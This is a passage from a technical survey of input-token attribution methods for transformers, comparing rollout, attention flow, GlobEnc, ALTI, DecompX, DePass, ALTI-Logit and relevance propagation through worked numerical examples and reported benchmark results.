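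Part of the gap between the two methods probably comes from what they pass on to the next layer. GlobEnc keeps only each vector's length after the second normalisation, which has already cancelled much of the change in length. DecompX also keeps the changes in direction. In the modified running example, the network leaves B ahead in length, but B's part now contains −0.30 in the first dimension, where it was previously zero. If a class's score depended on that dimension, B would have become evidence against the class, a change that DecompX can record and GlobEnc can't.

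Small changes can also compound over many layers. If each of twelve layers lengthened one token's part by 10% relative to another's, the ratio of their lengths would roughly triple. Kobayashi and colleagues compared maps within one layer at a time, so their figures do not include this accumulation, and they did not measure the effect on a prediction. A modest change in each layer's map is therefore consistent with a large loss of faithfulness in the final scores.

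The DecompX result may still overstate how much the feed-forward block redistributes influence between tokens. Removing the block's output means the parts no longer add up to the vectors the model computed. Later layers and the classification head then receive these incomplete parts, which could account for some of the lost AOPC. A cleaner test would keep the feed-forward output but divide it in proportion to each token's share of the input, so that the sums stay correct and only the redistribution is removed. Modarressi and colleagues did not run this comparison.

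This evidence suggests that any attribution method that carries vectors through a BERT-style model should include the feed-forward network. Including it modestly improves methods that reduce each layer to a matrix of lengths. Both kinds of method need to include the whole feed-forward block, because the residual connection and normalisation reduce the changes that a map would show at the network's output.

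### Llama-class models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published either kind of measurement for a Llama-class model. The largest text-generating model Kobayashi and colleagues tested had 125 million parameters, and neither it nor GPT-2 has the gated feed-forward blocks that Llama uses.

*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) comes close to filling this gap. It applies integrated gradients separately to a layer's attention and feed-forward steps, multiplies the results, and compares them with integrated gradients for the whole layer. The agreement depended mainly on the baseline for the attention step, and the baseline for the feed-forward step made little difference. But the experiments again used BERT-base, and the method's feed-forward step gives each attention head a single score, which scales every token that arrives through that head by the same factor. The method therefore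 can't detect when the network strengthens one of those tokens at another's expense.

*The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) compares the strength of the feed-forward network in each layer of pre-trained large language models with a theoretical threshold above which the network, rather than attention, would determine where the token representations move. The results suggest that the network dominates in some regions of the representation space, though the paper calls this part of the work preliminary. A network could move a representation a long way without much changing each token's share of it, so the network's strength can't be used to measure how much it changes the attribution.

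The best indirect evidence comes from Hong and colleagues, who carried token contributions through the feed-forward blocks of Llama and Qwen2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their main experiments don't isolate the block's effect, because they compare the complete method with other methods. But when they compared splitting rules on Llama-2-7b-chat, they changed only how the feed-forward output was divided, and the masking results differed greatly. The division would hardly matter that much if the block had little influence on the token scores. It is unknown how much of that influence reflects the model and how much comes from errors that a poor rule introduces.

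## Combining the layers

The methods so far explain one layer at a time, but from the second layer on, each position holds a mixture of tokens. Attributing a whole model's prediction therefore means tracing each mixture back to the input tokens. Existing methods either multiply the layers' score matrices or carry the contribution vectors through every layer.

### Rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which needs only the attention weights:

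1. In each layer $\ell$, average the attention weights over the heads. This gives a matrix $A_\ell$ whose rows each add up to 1.
2. Add the residual connection as an identity matrix and give both terms equal weight: $\hat{A}_\ell = 0.5A_\ell + 0.5I$.
3. Multiply the matrices of all layers: $R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1$.

Row $i$ of $R$ holds the input tokens' scores for position $i$ after the last layer. For a BERT classifier, the start token's row is the relevant one.

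The matrix product multiplies the weights along each path from a token to a position and adds the results. In the running example, position B had mean weights of 0.65 on A and 0.35 on B in the first layer, which become 0.325 and 0.675 once the residual connection is included. Suppose position A's row in that layer is 0.9 and 0.1, and position B's row in a second layer is 0.2 and 0.8. Token A then reaches position B through position A with a weight of $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ and through position B with a weight of $0.8 \times 0.325 = 0.26$. These add up to a rollout score of 0.44 for token A, and token B's score is 0.56.

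The equal weighting comes from writing the attention block as $x + Ax = (A + I)x$ and rescaling the rows to add up to 1. Equal weighting would be right if attention copied vectors unchanged, but the value and output projections alter them. The measured mixing ratios showed that BERT-base mixes far less than equal weighting assumes, and the difference grows with depth. Over twelve layers, the path that uses only residual connections has a weight of $0.5^{12}$, or 0.02%, under equal weighting, compared with about 8% at the measured ratio.

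In GlobEnc, Modarressi and colleagues replaced rollout's fixed weight of one half with each position's measured mixing ratio and kept the attention weights. The rank correlation with gradient scores rose from −0.24 to 0.19 on SST-2, from −0.05 to 0.27 on MNLI and from 0.13 to 0.53 on HateXplain. Much of rollout's weakness on these models therefore came from the equal weighting.

### Attention flow

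Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the chosen position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so attention flow takes the smallest weight on a path, whereas rollout multiplies the weights. In the example, token A gets $0.2 + 0.325 = 0.525$ and token B gets $0.1 + 0.675 = 0.775$. These scores add up to more than 1 because the method calculates each token's maximum separately.

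To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention-based scores on 2,000 sentences.

| Rank correlation with the effect of replacing a word | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
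|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both methods did much better than the last layer's raw attention, but rollout's 0.71 is barely higher than the 0.69 for the first layer's raw attention. The benefit was also small on a more realistic model, a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. On 100 sentences, the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

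Attention flow has never been as widely used as rollout, probably because it is slow. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason.

### Rollout in text-generating models

Abnar and Zuidema tested only models in which every position can attend to every other. They warned that both methods would favour the first tokens in a text generator, because later positions can attend to early tokens but not the reverse. They said users should first correct for how many tokens each position can attend to.

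Attention sinks make this bias severe. The first position can attend only to itself, so any score that reaches it in the product stays there. Suppose every position puts a weight of 0.3 on the first token, the threshold Gu and colleagues used for a sink. That weight is halved, so each layer moves 15% of the remaining score to the first token. After 32 layers, all the other tokens together have $0.85^{32}$, or about 0.5%, of the score.

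Jantsch and colleagues tested rollout, which multiplies the layers' attention together, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured how much of the correct answer's probability remained when they kept only the highest-scored tokens, minus how much remained when they removed those tokens. On short factual prompts, rollout scored 2.5, compared with 19.2 for the last token's attention averaged over the model and 8.6 for a random ranking. Rollout did better than random on passages with questions (28.9) and on film reviews (7.1), but averaged attention scored higher on both (72.4 and 11.5).

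Some researchers still use rollout for a narrower purpose. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to regression transformers but takes the result to describe only propagation through attention, not how the hidden states develop.

### Better scores in the same product

GlobEnc and ALTI keep the matrix product but replace the attention weights. If $C_\ell$ holds the scores for layer $\ell$, then

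$$R = C_L \cdots C_2 C_1$$

GlobEnc fills $C_\ell$ with vector lengths and ALTI with distance-based scores. Both already include the residual connection, so neither needs the fixed half. Ferrando and colleagues compared all three versions on BERT with their token-removal test:

| Average drop in probability | SST-2 | IMDB | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
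| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

The three methods combine the layers in the same way, so the differences must come from the scores for single layers. Multiplying matrices of good layer scores can evidently be useful, at least in a model of BERT's size.

### What the product loses

A score matrix has one number for each pair of positions, so multiplying these matrices can't record the direction of the vectors. Suppose token A reaches position B by two paths, one contributing $(1, 0)$ and the other $(-1, 0)$. The vectors cancel, and later layers receive nothing from A. Rollout adds a positive weight for each path, so extra paths can only raise a token's score, even when their vectors cancel.

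The product also divides what a position passes on among the input tokens in proportion to their shares of the position's vector, but a head may read only part of that vector. After the feed-forward block in the running example, position B held $(2.4, 0)$ from token A and $(-1.2, 1.2)$ from token B. Suppose position A holds $(1, 0)$ from token A and $(0, 0.5)$ from token B. In the second layer, a single head puts a weight of 0.5 on each position, and its value and output projections keep only the second number of each vector. Position B then receives $(0, 0.25)$ from position A and $(0, 0.6)$ from itself.

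All of this comes from token B, because the second number in each of token A's parts is zero. But a product of length-based scores represents A's part of each position only by its share, which is 67% at position A and 59% at position B, so it would attribute 61% of the attention output to A. Better scores for each layer cannot fix this, because the error comes from multiplying them.

### Vector propagation

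DecompX avoids both problems by keeping the vectors. Write $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ for input token $k$'s part of the vector at position $i$. Modarressi and colleagues update these parts as follows, using the attention weights, normalisation divisors and activation ratios from the model's ordinary run:

1. **Start at the embeddings.** Each position holds only its own token, so $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ is the whole input vector $x_i$ if $i = k$ and zero otherwise.
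2. **Attention.** Each head moves every token's part separately:

$$c_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}^h \, x_{j \leftarrow k} W_V^h W_O^h$$

3. **Residual connection.** Add $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ to $c_{i \leftarrow k}$. In a single-layer analysis, the whole residual vector belongs to position $i$. Here it is already a mixture, so each token keeps its own part of it.
4. **Rest of the layer.** Apply the normalisation and feed-forward rules to each part, add the residual parts again and normalise them. DecompX shares out each bias when it comes up.
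5. **Next layer.** Use the new parts as the input and repeat from step 2.

These steps follow BERT's order of components. For a Pre-LN model, the normalisation steps move ahead of attention and the feed-forward network.

For the second layer of the running example, step 2 gives $(0, 0)$ for token A and $(0, 0.85)$ for token B. Step 3 then gives $(2.4, 0)$ for token A, which is unchanged as expected, and $(-1.2, 2.05)$ for token B. Their sum is $(1.2, 2.05)$, which is also what the model computes by adding $(0, 0.85)$ to the old vector $(1.2, 1.2)$.

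The same check works in a real model. After every layer, the parts at each position should add up to the hidden state that the model computed:

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}$$

If biases have their own entry, the sum must include it. Hong and colleagues start the same way and use the same check for Llama and Qwen2 models. If the sums differ by more than rounding error, comparing them layer by layer shows where the mistake began. Even if the sums match, the feed-forward rule may still be wrong.

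### Propagation compared with rollout

To isolate the effect of propagation, Modarressi and colleagues removed the classification head from DecompX and scored each token by the length of its final vector. They compared this version with a version of GlobEnc that includes the feed-forward network. The main remaining difference is that DecompX passes whole vectors between layers, while GlobEnc passes only their lengths, although GlobEnc as published also leaves out biases. The table also includes ALTI, which they tested on the same datasets.

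| AOPC (higher is better) | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc with feed-forward network (rollout) | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI (rollout) | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| DecompX without classification head (propagation) | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

The results for propagation were mixed, although Modarressi and colleagues describe its benefit as clear. Propagation improved on GlobEnc on three datasets, by 0.026 to 0.058, but did worse on SST-2. The model's accuracy after masking showed the same pattern. ALTI also beat propagation on SST-2 and HateXplain, despite using rollout and leaving out the feed-forward network.

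So propagation alone brings a modest and uneven gain. One likely reason is that measuring only the length of the final vectors discards the direction that propagation preserved. With the classification head included, DecompX reached 0.627 on SST-2, more than twice its score without the head. The strongest argument for propagating vectors is therefore that the head needs them as input, and rollout doesn't produce them.

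### The cost in memory and computation

For $N$ tokens, each of the $N$ positions needs $N$ vectors of $d$ numbers, or $N^2 d$ numbers in all. Only one layer's parts have to be in memory at a time, but they take up a lot of space:

| Text | Vector size $d$ | Bytes per number | Memory for one layer's parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 768 | 4 | 0.8 GB |
| 4,096 tokens | 4,096 | 2 | 137 GB |
| 32,768 tokens | 4,096 | 2 | 8,800 GB |

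These figures leave out the model and the feed-forward network's intermediate values, which take several times more memory unless the program handles a few positions at a time. In a text generator, nearly half the parts are zero because no position can receive anything from later tokens. Skipping them nearly halves the memory, but doubling the prompt length still quadruples it. A rollout matrix for 4,096 tokens needs only 34 MB at 2 bytes per number, since a program can reduce each vector to a score and then discard the vector.

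Computation also grows by a factor of roughly $N$, because each part passes through the same weight matrices as a full hidden state. In a text generator the factor is half that, or about 2,000 for a prompt of 4,096 tokens. Hong and colleagues call the overhead minimal because the parts can run in parallel. That may be fair for the short prompts in their attribution tests, but parallel hardware doesn't remove the extra arithmetic for long ones.

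If the analyst uses the ratio rule and keeps biases separate, a program can compute each token's part independently once the ordinary run has fixed the multipliers. It can then save memory by propagating a few tokens at a time, though this doesn't reduce the total computation. This is harder with the softmax rule and AbsDot, because both divide by a sum over all the tokens.

The other way is to attribute predictions to units larger than tokens. Hong and colleagues define their method for any number of parts $M$, so storage is $NMd$. Treating a 4,096-token prompt as 20 passages would reduce storage from 137 GB to 0.7 GB and also cut computation. This is often the more useful explanation for a long prompt, since a user may want to know which document the answer came from before asking which word. Scoring every token in a long prompt requires a different approach, such as the backward calculation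 that Jantsch and colleagues use.

### Starting after the first layers

Even with enough memory, carrying vectors through every layer may not give the best scores. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) applied these methods to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small square patches. Most of the methods did worse than established ones for images.

Rollout had trouble partly because multiplying many small numbers left scores close to zero. ALTI also sets negative scores to zero in every layer, so its maps for the model ViT Base were almost entirely zero and less faithful than random scores. ALTI was competitive on another model, EVA Large. GlobEnc's scores vanished on EVA Large but not on ViT Base.

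DecompX doesn't multiply score matrices, but its maps were noisy when propagation began in the early layers. Starting later made them much better. A later start means treating the hidden state at each position in layer $m$ as if it belonged entirely to that position's patch, then propagating from there. Since the best starting layer was hard to choose, Mehri and colleagues ran the method from several layers and added up the maps. Their PLUS method uses every layer as a starting point, and SkipPLUS uses only those from the middle onwards:

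$$\text{SkipPLUS} = \sum_{\ell=m}^{L-1} \text{attribution starting at layer } \ell, \qquad m = \lceil L/2 \rceil$$

The experiments used EVA Large and ViT Base with 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and a third model with 2,000 bone X-rays. Each test removed or inserted the highest-scored patches first and tracked the model's accuracy and the probability of the correct class. DecompX with SkipPLUS beat every other method tested, including ordinary DecompX, except in the insertion tests on EVA Large, where it came close to the best.

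This result is surprising because each position already holds a mixture by layer $m$, and propagation was meant to trace that mixing. If ignoring the mixing gives better scores than tracing it, the tracing must introduce errors, and they seem to build up with depth. The parts always add up correctly, but they can still be wrong, because opposing errors in two parts cancel in the sum. If each layer lengthened two opposing parts by 20%, they would be about 9 times as long after 12 layers and more than 300 times as long after 32. The ratio rule can create large opposing parts like these.

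Adding up several maps may also help by averaging out noise, and PLUS improved the scores without skipping any layers. But averaging can't explain why DecompX improved with a single later start.

Mehri and colleagues left text transformers for future work, and words may behave differently from image patches. A vision transformer can lose many random patches and still recognise the object, whereas the early layers of a text model may combine "not" with "good" and so determine the prediction. Skipping those layers by default would hide this step. It is safer to use the result as a check on a text model, by propagating once from the embeddings and once from a middle layer, and treating a token's score with caution if it differs between the two runs.

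## Turning contribution vectors into a score for a prediction

Vector propagation produces one vector per input token, which describes the token's contribution to the final representation at the position that makes the prediction. To explain the prediction, a method must then convert each vector into a number that is positive if the token raised the score of the chosen output and negative if it lowered the score.

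### Length and direction

A length is never negative, and it stays the same whichever output one asks about. A logit depends on direction. A text generator computes the logit of token $w$ as the dot product of the final vector with a learned vector $u_w$, the target direction for that token. Since the final vector is the sum of the tokens' parts, the dot product splits in the same way:

$$\mathrm{logit}_w = x_i \cdot u_w = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k} \cdot u_w$$

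In the running example, the ratio rule left position B with $(2.4, 0)$ from A and $(-1.2, 1.2)$ from B after the first feed-forward block. If the model made its prediction from this vector, the scores would depend on the target direction:

| Target direction | A's score | B's score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 2.4 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

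B's part has a length of 1.70 in every row, but it adds nothing to the logit for $(1, 1)$ because its two entries cancel. It lowers the logit for $(1, 0)$ and supplies the whole logit for $(0, 1)$.

The choice of feed-forward rule still affects the scores. Under the softmax rule, the parts were $(1.17, 0)$ and $(0.03, 1.2)$, so for the direction $(1, 1)$ A scores 1.17 and B scores 1.23. The scores add up to the full logit of 2.4 under both rules, but the softmax rule divides it almost equally between A and B, while the other rule attributes all of it to A.

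Word alignment allows a fairly direct comparison between scoring vectors by their length and scoring them by their effect on the logit. In the translation experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, scoring by length gave an alignment error rate of 41.4% for the output word in the best layer. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) used the same setup but scored each German word's vector by what it added to the logit of the correct English word. The error fell to 26.0%, while a score based on distance to the output, as in ALTI, gave 38.8%. On M2M, a 12-layer multilingual translation model, the error was 27.3% with the logit score and 36.4% with the distance score.

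### Through a classification head

A BERT classifier doesn't compute its class scores with a single dot product. It passes the start token's vector through a small two-layer network:

$$y = \tanh(x_{\mathrm{start}} W_{\mathrm{pool}} + b_{\mathrm{pool}})\,W_{\mathrm{cls}} + b_{\mathrm{cls}}$$

DecompX treats this head as one more feed-forward network. It multiplies each token's part by $W_{\mathrm{pool}}$, applies the ratio rule to the activation function, multiplies by $W_{\mathrm{cls}}$ and divides the biases among the tokens. Each token then has a score for each class, and the scores for a class add up to its logit. Tanh passes through the origin and never decreases, so it satisfies both conditions that DecompX sets for the ratio rule.

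Suppose one unit in the head has input weights $(1, 1)$ and reads the vector at position B. Its input is 2.4 and its output is 0.98, so the ratio of output to input is 0.41 and A receives the full 0.98. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by A's input would give A only 0.08, because the slope of tanh at 2.4 is about 0.03.

When Modarressi and colleagues removed the classification head and scored tokens by the length of their final vectors, AOPC dropped sharply, and by more than when they left out the feed-forward network or the biases. One likely reason is that ranking by length can put tokens that count strongly against the predicted class near the top, and masking those tokens raises the class's probability. The ablation removes direction and sign together, so it can't separate their effects.

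The length of a token's contribution vector doesn't show which label the token supports. In one MNLI example, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it predicted that the sentence follows. Methods that ignore the classification head marked the words "or bolted" as important. With the head included, DecompX attributed little of the predicted label's score to those words, which mattered for the contradiction label instead. Replacing the head with one trained for a different task wouldn't change a length-based score at all.

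### Through the next-token logits

For text generators, Hong and colleagues compute DePass scores as the dot product of each token's final part with the target direction. In their worked example, a Llama-type model reads a sentence about an artist who lives in Berlin, ending in "the capital of", and completes it with "Germany". The token "capital" contributed 5.27 to the "Germany" logit, "Berlin" 3.48 and "artist" 1.14.

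Models such as GPT-2 and Llama normalise the final vector before computing the logits. The DePass paper includes this step in its description of the model but omits it from the attribution formula, so implementing the formula literally may give scores the wrong sign. In the running example, the final vector $(1.2, 1.2)$ has a root mean square of 1.2. If the learned weights of the last RMSNorm are 2 and 0.5, A's part becomes $(4, 0)$ and B's becomes $(-2, 0.5)$. B's score for the direction $(1, 1)$ is then −1.5 instead of 0. Comparing the sum of the scores with the model's logit would reveal the omission.

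The target direction can also be the weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, instead of a direction belonging to an output. Hong and colleagues trained a probe to recognise untruthful content, then masked the prompt tokens that contributed most to untruthfulness. Llama-2-7b-chat completed 57.5% of a set of factual statements correctly without extra information and 10.2% when the prompt contained misinformation. Masking by DePass scores raised this to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for TACS, a method that judges each token by the hidden state at its own position. DePass did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, all except the two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

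### The difference between two logits

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A token that raises all the plausible answers equally therefore has a high score for each of them without helping the model choose. To explain why a model preferred $w$ to an alternative $f$, one can attribute the difference between their logits:

$$\mathrm{logit}_w - \mathrm{logit}_f = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k} \cdot (u_w - u_f)$$

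Yin and Neubig proposed contrastive explanations of this kind for language models in 2022. In the running example, let $w$ have the direction $(1, 1)$ and $f$ the direction $(1, 0)$. Their logits are 2.4 and 1.2. Under the ratio rule, A adds 2.4 to both, so it contributes nothing to the difference. B adds 0 to the logit of $w$ and −1.2 to the logit of $f$, so it accounts for the whole difference of 1.2. By contrast, A accounts for all of the logit of $w$ when that logit is considered alone.

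The softmax rule gives the same result for this difference, 0 for A and 1.2 for B. The two rules differ only in how they treat a neuron that writes to the first dimension, which both outputs use equally. A contrast can remove some of the uncertainty about the feed-forward split, but only where the part that the rules treat differently affects both outputs equally.

For the Berlin prompt, the word "capital" probably raises the logits of many countries. The difference between the logits for "Germany" and "France" would then depend more on "Berlin" than the logit for "Germany" alone does. The explanation also becomes narrower, because it covers only one alternative, and another might produce a different ranking. A two-class classifier has only one alternative, but for a text generator the user has to pick one that makes sense for the question.

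### ALTI-Logit

Ferrando and colleagues developed a method for text generators that splits the logit without carrying a vector for every token through every layer. It combines exact logit contributions with the ALTI version of rollout:

1. Write the final vector at the last position $t$ as the sum of everything that the model added to the residual path there, which is the token's embedding, the attention output of each layer and the feed-forward output of each layer.
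2. Take the dot product of each term with $u_w$. The results show how much each component raised or lowered the logit.
3. Split each attention output by position. If $c^{\ell}_{t,j}$ is the vector that position $j$ supplies in layer $\ell$, its effect on the logit is $c^{\ell}_{t,j} \cdot u_w$.
4. Divide that effect among the input tokens, since position $j$ already holds a mixture. Each token $s$ receives the share $R^{\ell-1}_{j,s}$ that ALTI's rollout gives it at position $j$ before layer $\ell$.
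5. Add up each token's amounts over all layers:

$$\mathrm{score}_w(s) = \sum_\ell \sum_j \big(c^{\ell}_{t,j} \cdot u_w\big)\,R^{\ell-1}_{j,s}$$

In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so its score is $5 + 1 = 6$.

The two-layer version of the running example shows what this leaves unassigned. Suppose the prediction comes from position B after the second layer's attention, and the target direction is $(1, 1)$. By ALTI's measure, token A makes up two thirds of the vector at position A and one third of the vector at position B.

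| Component | Effect on the logit | Assigned to A | Assigned to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding at position B | 1.00 | – | – |
| Attention, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Feed-forward network, layer 1 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Attention, layer 2 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Total | 3.25 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

The feed-forward output contributes to the logit, but ALTI-Logit doesn't trace it back to any token. It also leaves the last token's own embedding out of the scores. Carrying the vectors through with the ratio rule would assign the full logit, 2.40 to A and 0.85 to B. It would also assign all of the second layer's 0.85 to B, whereas ALTI-Logit gives A 0.37 of it because it uses rollout shares.

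A feed-forward network's output at an earlier position can still contribute to the token scores if attention later moves it to the last position. ALTI then divides that output according to the attention mixing alone. Only the feed-forward outputs at the last position remain entirely unassigned.

Ferrando and colleagues' analysis of individual neurons suggests that the unassigned part can matter. One neuron favoured singular nouns after "this" or "that", which helped the model prefer "movie" to "movies" after "William described this". Another favoured singular verbs when the subject's main noun was singular. ALTI-Logit credits these effects to the feed-forward block, so neither the determiner nor the subject gets credit for activating the neuron.

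Ferrando and colleagues tested logit differences on GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models, using sentences in which a known word determines the correct continuation. For example, the main noun of the subject determines whether "has" or "have" is correct. ALTI-Logit and a simpler version without step 4 both ranked the decisive word higher than gradient-based methods and word removal did. The two versions performed similarly overall, but ALTI-Logit did better when the decisive word was far from the prediction.

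A model could use a different cue from the one a grammarian would choose, so this agreement doesn't prove the scores are faithful. But in GPT-2 XL, the decisive words contributed less to the logit difference when the model preferred the wrong form, which suggests that the scores reflect something the model relies on.

### Working backwards from the logit

The methods so far carry the tokens' parts forwards and compare them with the target direction at the end. If every multiplier is a constant, one can instead carry the target direction backwards and compare it with the token embeddings. Let $M_k$ be the product of all the fixed matrices and multipliers between token $k$'s embedding and the final vector, summed over every path. With $x_k$ as a row vector and $u_w$ as a column,

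$$(x_k M_k)\,u_w = x_k\,(M_k u_w)$$

The left side is the forward calculation and the right side is the backward one. They give the same number.

In the running example, the target direction at the feed-forward block's output is $(1, 1)$. The residual connection passes it back unchanged. The active neuron writes to $(1, 0)$, which has a dot product of 1 with the target, and its ratio is 1, so it adds its input weights, $(3, -1)$. The inactive neuron adds nothing. The target direction at the block's input is therefore $(4, 0)$. Its dot products with the input's parts from A, $(0.6, 0)$, and B, $(0, 1.2)$, are 2.4 and 0, as before.

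The backward route needs one vector per position instead of one for every pair of a position and a token. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the backward vectors take up 34 MB per layer at 2 bytes per number, compared with 137 GB for the forward parts. But each backward pass explains only one logit, or one difference between logits, while the forward parts can explain any number of outputs. The equivalence also requires a rule that treats every part alike, which excludes the softmax rule and AbsDot because their shares depend on the sizes of the individual parts.

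#### Relevance propagation

The backward calculation is older than transformers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in 2015 for image classifiers, starts with the output score, here the logit, and redistributes it one layer at a time until it reaches the input. Each layer should pass on exactly the amount it receives, a requirement called conservation. If every layer does this, the input scores add up to the logit.

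Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, examined why a simpler backward method, gradient × input, breaks conservation in transformers. This method multiplies each input number by the gradient of the output with respect to it. They found two causes:

- Normalisation removes nearly all of the total. If one doubles a vector, its normalised version stays almost the same, so the gradient in the vector's own direction is close to zero. The sum of gradient × input over the vector's entries is therefore close to zero too.
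- In attention, the gradient also runs through the softmax. This adds a term that depends on how the attention scores vary with the vectors they select, and the total no longer matches.

Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation's divisor as constants and then compute gradient × input as usual. In the code, they do this by calling a "detach" function at each of those places. The input scores then added up to nearly the output score on a film-review model and an image model. They think the biases caused most of the remaining gap.

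These rules match the forward split component by component:

| Component | Forward split | Backward rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Multiply each part by the fixed weight and the projections | Share relevance in proportion to the weighted vectors |
| Normalisation | Divide every part by the same number | Treat the divisor as a constant |
| Activation function | Multiply every part by $g(S)/S$ | Pass the neuron's relevance back unchanged |
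| Residual connection | Add the parts from both paths | Share relevance between the paths by what each supplied |

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the rule for activation functions the identity rule and notes that early versions of LRP for transformers lacked it. Ali and colleagues used the ordinary gradient instead. For ReLU this makes no difference, because the slope equals the ratio of output to input. For GELU with an input of 1, the slope is 1.08 and the ratio is 0.84, so their scores don't exactly match those of a forward split with the ratio rule.

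### Tokens that only steer attention

DecompX, DePass, ALTI-Logit and the LRP method of Ali and colleagues treat attention weights as constants, so a token gets credit for what its value vectors carry but not for its influence on where other positions attend. Ali and colleagues state this consequence for their method, in which the query side of attention receives no relevance.

A method that treats attention weights as fixed can miss a token's effect on those weights. Suppose that a prompt ends with token R, and that a head at this position attends to tokens P and Q. With an attention weight of 1, P would add 2 to the logit and Q would add nothing. R's query gives P an attention score of 2.2 and Q a score of 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the head adds 1.8 to the logit. If R's query had scored P and Q equally, both weights would have been 0.5 and the head would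 have added only 1.0. In this sense, R is responsible for 0.8 of the logit, but a method with fixed weights attributes 1.8 to P and 0 to R.

A word in an instruction could act like R, for instance by specifying which of two names in a passage the model should report. Hong and colleagues present fixed weights as an advantage because fixing them removes second-order effects and makes the parts add up exactly. But those effects are part of how the model reached its answer, and a method can satisfy completeness even if it leaves them out.

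#### Dividing credit between weight and value

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat et al., 2024) splits credit equally between an attention weight and the value it multiplies. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 2, the product is 1. A method that treats attention as fixed assigns all of it to the value, while AttnLRP assigns 0.5 to each. AttnLRP then propagates the weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys, and from there to the tokens that produced them.

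The equal division has some justification, because integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also give each factor of a product half the credit, as they did for a gated neuron with ReLU. But zero is an odd baseline for an attention weight, since a head that attends equally to $n$ tokens gives each a weight of $1/n$. Even for such a head, AttnLRP moves half the credit away from the values.

It also loses credit at the softmax. For position $i$, let $v_j$ now stand for what token $j$'s value would add to the logit at full weight, and let $\bar v_i$ be the average of these amounts under the attention weights. The effect of a small change in the attention score $s_{ij}$ is

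$$\delta_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,(v_j - \bar v_i)$$

The rule multiplies half of $\delta_{ij}$ by $s_{ij}$ and splits the result equally between the query and the key. In the example, P has $\delta = 0.9 \times (2 - 1.8) = 0.18$. Half of that times 2.2 is about 0.2, so R's query and P's key receive 0.1 each.

| Method | P's score | R's score | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention weights | 1.80 | 0 | 0 |
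| Half to the weight, half to the value | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

R now gets credit for only an eighth of the 0.8 that its steering added. The head's attention is already concentrated, so a small change in its attention scores barely changes the weights, and $\delta$ is small. The tokens' scores also sum to 0.70 less than the head's output. This is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one, because a user can no longer detect coding mistakes by checking that the tokens' scores add up to the logit.

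The extra rules add little computation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies relevance scores to forecasting models using an efficient form of AttnLRP, which multiplies the input by a modified gradient and needs a single backward pass.

Holding the attention weights fixed did little harm in Ali and colleagues' tests. They began with a text of unknown tokens, restored the original tokens from most to least relevant, and averaged the probability of the correct class. On SST-2, gradient × input scored 0.847. Holding only the attention weights fixed gave 0.855, holding only the normalisation fixed gave 0.907, and holding both fixed gave 0.908. When the normalisation was already fixed, fixing the attention weights too improved the result on all nine datasets, by at most 0.015.

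In that comparison, fixed weights did slightly better than an ordinary gradient through the softmax, but that gradient is itself a poor way to credit tokens for influencing where attention goes. Most of the text datasets also involved sentiment, emotion or hate speech, where the decisive words usually carry the evidence themselves. Prompts that depend on instructions would be a harder test.

### Dual Path Attribution

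In *Dual Path Attribution* (2026), Jantsch, Koh and colleagues combine the backward route with credit for steering in Llama-class models. They presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICML that year, and they call it Layer-wise Target Propagation in a later version of the paper.

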